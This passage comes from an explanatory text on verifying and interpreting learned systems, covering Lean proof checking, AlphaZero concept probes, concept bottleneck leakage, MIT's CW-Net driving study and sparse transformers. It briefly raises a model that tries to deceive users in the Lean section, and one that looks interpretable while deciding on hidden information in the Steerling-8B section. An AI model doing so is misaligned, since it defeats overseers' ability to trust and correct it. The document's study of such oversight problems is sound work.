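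Anyone can confirm a counterexample by running the network on it, but a claim that none exists has to be taken on trust unless the tool also writes a proof that another program can check. Ladner and colleagues want to require such proofs eventually. The need is growing, since an AI coding assistant wrote most of the second-place tool, Vibecheck, in two months. Vibecheck made no errors in the main track, but checkable proofs would let others verify its results regardless of how it was written.

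Language models still mostly cannot be formally verified. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) explains that the number of possible inputs grows exponentially with their length. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so there are about 10^47 possible ten-token inputs, and a verifier that can only run the model may have to try them all. Proofs are possible for narrow sets of inputs. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) verified how a system the size of GPT-2 closes quotation marks, but only on a specified set of prompts and for a component the researchers had built themselves. They also found a counterexample outside that set.

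### Mathematics: checking the proof instead of the model

Mathematicians need to verify only what the model produces, not the model itself. In *Lean*, a programming language for mathematics, a person or an AI system writes a theorem and its proof as code. A small program called the *kernel* then checks that every step follows from the definitions and the rules of logic.

For example, to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, we can write the numbers as a = 2r and b = 2s, so a + b = 2(r + s). If a model writes 2rs instead of 2(r + s), the kernel rejects the proof, whether the model made an honest mistake, guessed at random or tried to deceive its users.

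Google DeepMind's AlphaProof worked this way at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. It learned by a method based on AlphaZero's, with Lean in place of the rules of a game. AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, and a companion program solved a geometry problem. Together, these results would have earned a silver medal. People had translated the problems into Lean by hand, and some solutions took up to three days.

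A year later, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems within the contest's time limit of four and a half hours a day. They wrote their proofs in ordinary prose, and people graded them. The developers had given up the automatic check and gained speed and convenience, but the models had also improved, so the comparison doesn't show how much using Lean reduces capability. People can manage to grade six short proofs, but it is much harder to find experts who can check hundreds of pages of new mathematics. Several major results that AI systems produced in 2026 came with machine-checked proofs.

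People still have to check that the formal statement means what they intended. Lean accepts a proof that 3 − 5 = 0 if the numbers are natural numbers, because it defines subtraction on them to stop at zero. It also accepts a proof that every even prime greater than 2 is divisible by 7, since no such prime exists. An expert has to read the statement and every definition it uses, and check Lean's list of the proof's assumptions to confirm that the proof adds none of its own. This is usually far less work than reading the proof. The expert also has to trust the kernel, but it is small, and other programmers have written independent checkers.

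### Where the guard gets its information

Unlike most guards, a proof checker has everything it needs in the file. A guard on a machine needs information about the state of the world. In one of Alshiekh and colleagues' experiments, a program learned to play the submarine game Seaquest from images of the screen. A guard called a shield made sure that the submarine surfaced before its oxygen ran out, and this did not lower the program's scores. But the shield took the depth, oxygen and number of rescued divers directly from the game's simulator, so it did not have to interpret pixels as the learner did.

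Outside a simulator, the guard has to get this information from sensors. The proofs about ACAS Xu concern the numbers that enter the network, so if a sensor places an intruder on the wrong side, the network can satisfy every proven property and still turn the drone towards it. Instruments can at least measure distance and angle, but a car's guard usually depends on a learned detector to find pedestrians. Like the trajectory check described earlier, it can't protect anyone the detector misses.

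Engineers can give the guard its own sensor, such as a radar that stops the car for any solid object ahead. The driving model and the guard are then less likely to fail together. But a cruder sensor raises f in the formula above, because the car will brake for harmless objects, and braking on a fast road is risky. The Simplex design works best when a simple action is nearly always safe, as with the warehouse cart.

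Writing a specification for what a camera sees is also hard, because nobody has a formula for "all images that contain a pedestrian". One set of problems in the 2026 competition avoids this by using a second network that generates an image of a road scene from five numbers, including the distance to the vehicle ahead. The tools then try to prove that the distance estimated from the image is close to the distance used to generate it. The two best tools proved 8 of these 21 properties and refuted 12. Each proof covers every image the second network can generate from the chosen range of numbers, but does not cover fog or an overturned lorry if that network never generates them.

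For assistants, even writing down the rule to check is hard. A program can check exactly whether a reply contains the word "guaranteed", but not whether it gives dangerous advice. Developers therefore use learned guards, such as GPT-4o's voice classifier, and can test them only on samples. The rules that steer Boltz are easier to specify because chemists can write down how far apart two atoms must be.

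## Rebuilding readable structure inside the learned model

A guard can stop a car before it hits a wall, but to find out why the planner chose that path, engineers have to read the model itself. Some researchers look for readable quantities in existing networks. This doesn't change the network, so it doesn't reduce performance, but the quantities they find may not affect the network's decisions. Others build networks that must base their decisions on quantities people have named, which can reduce performance.

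### Looking for human chess concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero learned chess without seeing a human game, so there was no guarantee that its network would represent ideas such as king safety. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, searched for such ideas with *linear probes*. A linear probe multiplies each internal number in one layer by a weight and adds up the products:

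g(z) = w_1 z_1 + w_2 z_2 + … + w_n z_n + b

The numbers z_1 to z_n are the layer's values for one chess position, and b is a constant. A training program leaves the network alone and adjusts only the weights and b, to make this total as small as possible:

Σ (g(z) − c)² + λ Σ |w_i|

Here c is the correct value of the concept, which ordinary code calculates from the board. The first sum runs over up to 100,000 positions from human games. The second term pushes most of the weights to zero, so the probe must read the concept from a few places rather than combine thousands. For yes-or-no concepts, a sigmoid turns the probe's result into a probability.

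The concepts included the hand-written terms of Stockfish 8's evaluation and 116 that the researchers coded themselves, such as whether a player still has both bishops. They scored each numerical probe on 30,000 new positions with

r² = 1 − (the probe's squared error) / (the squared error from always guessing the average)

A perfect probe scores 1, and one that does no better than guessing the average scores 0. The table combines their results with details from the longer preprint by McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021).

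| Concept | What the probes found in the trained network |
|---|---|
| Stockfish 8's total score | r² above 0.75 after 10 of the 20 layers |
| Whether the player can capture the enemy queen | High accuracy |
| Whether the opponent threatens checkmate in one move | Accuracy rises throughout the network |
| Stockfish 8's threats and imbalance terms | Best in an early layer, then a sharp drop |
| Concepts about pawns | Often poor, and close to zero for a few |

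For many concepts, probes did badly on the raw input and on an untrained network, so training had made the information easier to read. Accuracy usually rose over the first ten layers and then levelled off.

An r² of 0.75 still leaves a typical error of √(1 − 0.75), or half, of the standard deviation of the scores. If Stockfish's scores had a standard deviation of 2 pawns, the probe would typically be wrong by 1 pawn. Some of the largest errors had a common cause. In all 12 extreme cases where the probe scored White higher than Stockfish did, White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's evaluation did not need to account for this capture, because its search would play out the exchange. AlphaZero's network probably had to do some of that looking ahead itself.

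The probes give evidence that AlphaZero's network contains information similar to Stockfish's threats term, and they show the layer where that information is easiest to read. They don't replace the table that Stockfish used to print. Anyone can calculate the threats term from the board without AlphaZero.

### Does the network use what the probe finds?

Suppose a chess network has two internal numbers, z_1 and z_2. z_1 is 1 when the player can capture the queen, and z_2 is 1 when the player can give check. The network scores an attacking move as 3z_2. A probe can read z_1 perfectly even though z_1 has no effect on the score. If the two opportunities nearly always occur together in the test games, a probe for queen captures might also read z_2 instead of z_1 and still look accurate.

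To find out which number matters, a researcher can change one and run the rest of the network. Suppose both start at 1, so the score is 3. Setting z_1 to 0 leaves it at 3, while setting z_2 to 0 reduces it to 0. In a real network, a concept is usually spread over many numbers, so researchers often shift all of them along the probe's weights:

z′ = z + αw

A positive α should make the concept seem more present and a negative α less. If the network uses the concept, its choice of move should change accordingly.

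McGrath and colleagues did not run this test, and they explain in their preprint why it is hard. Changing the board to remove one concept often changes others. Changing the internal numbers directly can produce a combination that no real position would, and the later layers may then output nonsense. Jenner and colleagues reduced the second problem in their study of Leela by copying numbers from a real run on a slightly different puzzle. The large drop they measured in the correct move's probability is therefore better evidence that Leela uses the information than their probe's accuracy is.

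McGrath and colleagues did compare the concepts with AlphaZero's own evaluation v, by fitting

v ≈ tanh(w · c + b)

where c is now a list of concept values and tanh keeps the result between −1 and 1. When the list contained only piece counts, the fitted weights came close to the piece values that beginners learn. When it contained Stockfish's terms, material mattered early in training, and king safety and mobility mattered later. The imbalance term ended up with almost no weight, even though probes could read it in the early layers. An overseer who relied on those probes would have reported a concept that barely shows in the final evaluation. The fit is still only a correlation, so it does not prove that AlphaZero calculates its evaluation from the concepts with large weights.

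### Concepts that people did not have

A probe can find only concepts that someone has already defined. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) looked for concepts in AlphaZero that people didn't already know.

They started from AlphaZero's search, which prefers some lines of play to others. For a preferred line and a worse one from the same position, they looked for a list of weights v that satisfies

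v · z_t⁺ ≥ v · z_t⁻ at every step t

where z_t⁺ and z_t⁻ are the network's internal numbers t moves into the good and the bad line. Among the lists that satisfy this, they took the one with the smallest total size, which keeps most of the weights at zero. The result is a quantity that stays at least as high throughout the good plan as in the bad one, though nobody has said what it means.

To test these candidate concepts, Schut and colleagues trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that shared a concept, then checked whether it chose the full version's moves in new positions of the same kind. This test eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. They dropped 27.1% of the rest because the internal numbers from human games could account for them about as well as those from AlphaZero's games. About 17 of every 1,000 candidates would pass both filters.

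Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried puzzles based on the surviving concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles on the same concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

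Together the grandmasters went from 13 of 52 to 24 of 51. They improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed level on 3 and got worse on 2. No comparison group studied other difficult AlphaZero positions, so the grandmasters may simply have learned to expect strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this, though they think players at that level are harder to prime.

In one position from the study, most players would continue a promising attack on the black king, but AlphaZero withdrew its queen to regroup on the other side of the board. The researchers described the concept roughly as manoeuvring pieces across the whole board, and warned that any label would oversimplify it. This is worrying for oversight because a list of concepts that people write in advance, like the one McGrath and colleagues used, would not include it.

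### Concept bottlenecks: deciding from named concepts alone

*Concept bottleneck models* avoid the question of whether a network uses a concept by giving its final stage nothing else to use. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh and colleagues, 2020) describes networks of this kind that grade arthritis in knee x-rays and identify species of birds. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) writes the design as two functions:

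ĉ = g(x)

ŷ = f(ĉ)

The first function, g, turns an image x into predicted concepts ĉ, such as whether a knee has bone spurs or a narrowed joint. The second, f, computes the answer ŷ from those concepts alone. If f is a simple formula, it is as readable as the toy spam filter, although a network now supplies its inputs.

Suppose f grades a knee as s + 2n, where s is 1 for bone spurs and n is 1 for a narrowed joint. If the network detects the spurs but misses the narrowing, the grade is 1. A radiologist who sees the narrowing can set n to 1, which raises the grade to 3 without retraining. Koh and colleagues found that such corrections substantially improved accuracy. They also point out that these corrections aren't possible in a network that predicts concepts only as an extra output. Tesla's auxiliary outputs have the same limitation.

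The bottleneck reduced accuracy little or not at all on Koh and colleagues' x-rays, and by a few percentage points on their birds. The loss depends largely on the list of concepts. If two species differ only in their song, no list of visible features will separate them. People also have to label the concepts in thousands of images. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a method that avoids this labeling. A language model generates the concepts, and CLIP, a network that matches images with text, scores how well each one fits an image, so any errors CLIP makes end up in the labels.

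### Leakage

The bottleneck can fail even when every concept looks correct, because networks usually output a concept as a probability, and the exact value can carry information unrelated to the concept.

If two equally common species, A and B, both have black wings, a model whose only concept is "black wings" should identify the species with at most 50% accuracy, because the true answer is always yes. But training might lead g to output 0.90 for species A and 0.95 for species B, and f to answer "B" for anything above 0.925. The model would then identify every bird correctly, and it would still look readable because it detects black wings on every bird.

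This is called *leakage*. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures it as

leakage = max(model's accuracy − best possible accuracy from the true concepts, 0)

which is 50 percentage points here. The example also shows how leakage can make corrections harmful. If a user helpfully replaces 0.90 with 1, because the wings really are black, the model changes its correct answer from A to B.

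How developers train the two stages affects the risk. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) distinguishes three methods: training f on the true concepts, training g first and then f on the concepts g predicts, or training both together. Joint training also adjusts g to reduce errors in the final answer, which can lead g to encode extra information that helps f in the decimals of its concept predictions.

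Leakage is hard to notice because it doesn't make the answers worse. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) describes a test that keeps only concepts known to be irrelevant to the answer. If a simple classifier can still predict the answer from them, those concepts must carry information beyond their stated meaning.

Developers can stop the model from passing extra information through the decimals by rounding every concept to yes or no, as *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes. In the bird example, 0.90 and 0.95 both become 1, and accuracy falls to 50%. The model could still pass on the species by reporting a crest on every bird of species A, but this would now show up as a wrong concept. Other designs deliberately give f some unlabelled information from the image alongside the concepts. *In Defense of Information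 Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) treats such a bypass as a direct route for leakage. Waymo's software has a similar route, since the part that generates the car's path receives embeddings and also contributes to a readable list.

### A concept bottleneck in a real car

In *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2026) from MIT and the robotaxi company Motional added a bottleneck to an existing planner and tested it in a car. They call their design the *Concept-Wrapper Network*, or CW-Net.

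The original planner receives a list of detected objects and considers 146 possible paths. A network turns each path i and its surroundings into a list of numbers z_i, and a final layer R scores how closely the path resembles human driving. The car takes the path with the highest score. CW-Net replaces that final layer with two new ones:

original score = R(z_i)

new score = R′(C(z_i))

C estimates the probability of each of eight or ten concepts, depending on the version, such as "approaching stopped vehicle" and "close to cyclist". R′ scores the path using only those estimates. The researchers froze the rest of the network and trained C and R′ together to match people's labels and to choose the same paths as the original planner.

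Safety drivers then tried the car on a private track, with the probabilities on a screen. They had three surprises.

| What the car did | What the driver thought | What the screen showed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped before a passenger pick-up zone | The zone was the cause | "Close to another vehicle" | The driver moved the car away from some parked vehicles, and it drove on |
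| Stopped beside a traffic cone | The cone was the cause | "Approaching stopped vehicle", though there was none | The team removed the cone, and the car still stopped |
| Stopped safely for a cyclist | The planner had reacted to the cyclist | "Close to cyclist" below 1% | The driver began handing over control at lower speeds |

The cyclist case shows how a safety system can hide a fault. Perception had detected the cyclist, but the planner was not set up to receive cyclists as input and chose paths that would have hit one. A separate emergency system braked each time, so the car looked competent from outside. The low reading alone could have meant that C was bad at recognising cyclists, and only a later analysis established the cause.

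In the pick-up case, the researchers used a different version of CW-Net, in which the concept layer ran beside the original scoring layer instead of feeding into a new one, so the planner didn't have to use the concept "close to another vehicle". The driver's next step, moving the car, is better evidence because it tested the explanation directly.

### What people predicted better

Kenny and colleagues showed recordings of the three incidents to nine Motional drivers and engineers and 30 members of the public. Participants explained why the car acted as it did and predicted what it would do if something changed, such as the cone being removed. They answered first without the concept readings and then with them. On a measure that combined correctness and confidence, 8 of the 9 experts and 27 of the 30 members of the public understood the cause better with the readings. People whose understanding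 improved also tended to make better predictions.

In a second online study, 51 participants saw concept readings and a comparison group of 48 saw the car's speed and steering. Both groups watched clips from public roads in Las Vegas and answered questions about what the planner was taking in, why the car was behaving as it was, and what it would do in a changed situation. For surprising events, the concept readings raised scores by 1.29 standard deviations on the first type of question, 1.00 on the second, and 0.61 on the third, which measures prediction. The uncertainty range for the prediction result is 0.20 to 1.01.

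For ordinary events, the group with concept readings scored about half a standard deviation lower on why the car behaved as it did. The difference was not significant after correction for several comparisons, but a study of this size can't rule out some harm. The clips are also a weakness because, for safety, a person drove the car in Las Vegas while CW-Net ran in the background. The researchers picked moments when the person's driving resembled the planner's odd behaviour. The study therefore tested whether participants could interpret the readings while watching a car that the planner was not controlling.

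Nobody has yet shown that a driver can use CW-Net's readings in time to prevent a crash. The Rundown AI's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars* reports that the researchers describe CW-Net on their project page as a proof of concept and say drivers needed time to interpret the probabilities.

### Is there really no loss of performance?

Kenny and colleagues say that CW-Net makes a planner readable without sacrificing performance. Their evidence comes from the nuPlan simulator, where the modified planner differed from the original by less than 1% on every measure. The comparison is fair, but the original planner was not especially strong. It avoided collisions in over 90% of simulations when following a lane and in 81% when starting from a stop. *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (Tomov, 2026) describes the original as an earlier experimental version with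 notable gaps. A better planner might make finer distinctions that ten concepts can't express.

The concept readings were also poor. Averaged over the concepts, C detected 77% of the cases where a concept applied, but only 23% of its positive readings were right. The F1 score, which combines these two measures, was 0.31 out of 1, and close to zero for cyclists. Kenny and colleagues argue that a badly recognised concept can reveal something the planner has not learned, as happened with the cyclist.

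The planner drove almost exactly as before, even though the concepts it based its decisions on were often wrong. The speed and steering readings may have been enough to rank the paths, with the other concepts mattering little. Or the probabilities may have carried extra information, like the 0.90 and 0.95 in the bird example. Kenny and colleagues trained both layers together, which makes such leakage more likely, and they describe no test for it. They are right that the concept values determine the path, but those values may contain information that the names on the screen don't describe.

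### Language models with readable connections

A car's planner can work with ten concepts, at least in these tests, but a language model needs far more. Gao and colleagues train weight-sparse transformers without a predefined list of concepts. Training forces most of the weights to zero, and people then work out what the remaining connections do.

The circuit for closing a string in Python code has 12 parts and 9 connections. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark. Another has a positive value for a double mark and a negative one for a single mark. Later in the network, a component uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second, so the model can write the matching mark. Across all 20 tasks, circuits in the sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted text equally well.

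Gao and colleagues used a second circuit to predict a failure. To decide whether to close a list with one bracket or two, the model averages an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far. Suppose it writes two brackets whenever the average exceeds 0.15, a threshold invented for this example. A nested list with two open brackets in 10 tokens has an average of 0.2, so the model closes it correctly. With the same two brackets in 100 tokens, the average is only 0.02, so the model should write just one closing bracket. The researchers tested long lists, and the model failed in this way. Ordinary models of similar ability, whose circuits nobody had analyzed, also failed on long lists.

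This is stronger evidence than a plausible description of a circuit, because the description led to a new prediction that was correct. It also suggests that readable models too weak to deploy can be used to find faults in stronger ones. Gao and colleagues took a first step by training a sparse model together with "bridges" that translate its internal numbers into those of an ordinary model. When they changed the sparse model's value for quotation mark type and translated the change, the ordinary model became much more likely to write a single quotation mark. A similar edit on another task had a weaker effect.

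*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* extends this work from circuits to single weights, using Pythia-70m, an ordinary language model, as a control. One weight can take part in many circuits and do something different in each, so an explanation that fits one task may not fit another.

Sparse models of this kind need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as comparable ordinary models. Gao and colleagues expect better methods to reduce this gap, but they think it is unlikely ever to close. They suggest building readable models up to the level of GPT-3, released in 2020, or studying only a narrow and important behaviour of a larger model, such as deception.

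### A commercial model built around concepts

The company Guide Labs makes a much more optimistic claim. Its *Steerling-8B* (2026) introduces a language model whose outputs the company says it can trace to understandable concepts, to the input and to the training data. Users can strengthen or suppress a concept without retraining, which would let them constrain the model as well as inspect it. Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) traces harmful answers to particular concepts and suppresses those concepts. One example is a prompt that had led the model to write instructions for explosives.

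Guide Labs trained the model on 1.35 trillion tokens and says it performs "within range" of models trained on two to seven times as much data. This comparison doesn't measure the capability penalty, because the amount of training data also differs.

Four months later, Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) reported that capability and interpretability both improved as compute grew a thousandfold. This answers the worry that larger models must become harder to read, but it doesn't show that readable models perform as well as ordinary ones of the same size. For example, if a readable model's error fell from 40% to 20% as it grew, while an ordinary model's fell from 30% to 15%, the readable model would still make a third more errors at both sizes.

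A forum post, also called *Steerling-8B*, questions whether the concepts are faithful. According to the post, the model turns its final hidden states into concept values before choosing a token, and training rewards values that match people's labels. The post's author suspects the model could learn to look interpretable while its decisions depend on something else. Guide Labs' suppression experiments partly address this concern, since an output that changes when someone removes a concept must depend on that part of the model. But they would also succeed with a leaky concept. A better test would check whether suppressing "explosives" also changes answers about cooking, and whether the model can still describe a bomb when that concept is off.

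### Rudin's argument for simple models

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin would question whether many of these systems need an opaque network. In *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions* (2019), she argued that developers often assume a trade-off between accuracy and readability without testing it. She also argued that an explanation added afterwards must be wrong in some cases, because if it always matched the original model, people could use the explanation and discard the model.

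One of Rudin's examples is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. On data from Florida, a short list of rules was about as accurate. It predicts a new arrest within two years if the person

- is a man aged 18 to 20,
- is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, or
- has more than three prior offences.

Anyone can apply these rules by hand, notice a mistake in the person's record, or object that age and sex should not count. COMPAS is proprietary, so a defendant can do much less to challenge its score.

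The reason such rules exist, in Rudin's view, is that many different models often fit the same data almost equally well. If that set is large, it probably includes a readable one. A small calculation shows how large it can be. When a model is right about 70% of the time on 1,000 test cases, the margin of error is roughly

2 × √(0.7 × 0.3 / 1,000) ≈ 0.03

or three percentage points either way. The test can't reliably separate a model that scores 69% from one that scores 71%, so a developer can choose the readable one with no demonstrable loss.

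Rudin's claim is mainly about tables of data whose columns already mean something, such as age, income or number of offences. It is most plausible when the outcome is hard to predict, because then no model can do much better than the others. Google's hand-shaped search signals have inputs of this kind, such as counts of links and clicks, but Google still found it useful to add learned signals. Even with a good table, someone has to find the readable model among many candidates. If a rule can use any one or two of 30 yes-or-no facts, there are 465 possible conditions and about 46 billion ordered lists of four different conditions.

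The evidence suggests that readable models perform worse than opaque ones when the input is a chessboard, an image or a page of text. Single squares, pixels and words mean little until a model combines them, and the right answer is often predictable enough for a better model to be much more accurate. Stockfish's readable evaluation drew on decades of expert work but still ended up about 250 Elo weaker than the network. The sparse language models are also far less efficient than ordinary ones. Rudin's claim about tables may still hold, but these results limit how far developers can extend it to other inputs.

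For images, Rudin pointed to networks that compare parts of a picture with examples learned in training. Like concept bottlenecks, these networks make the last step readable. A radiologist can check that a narrowed joint adds two points to an arthritis grade, but a network still decides whether the joint is narrow, and nobody can read that decision in the same way.
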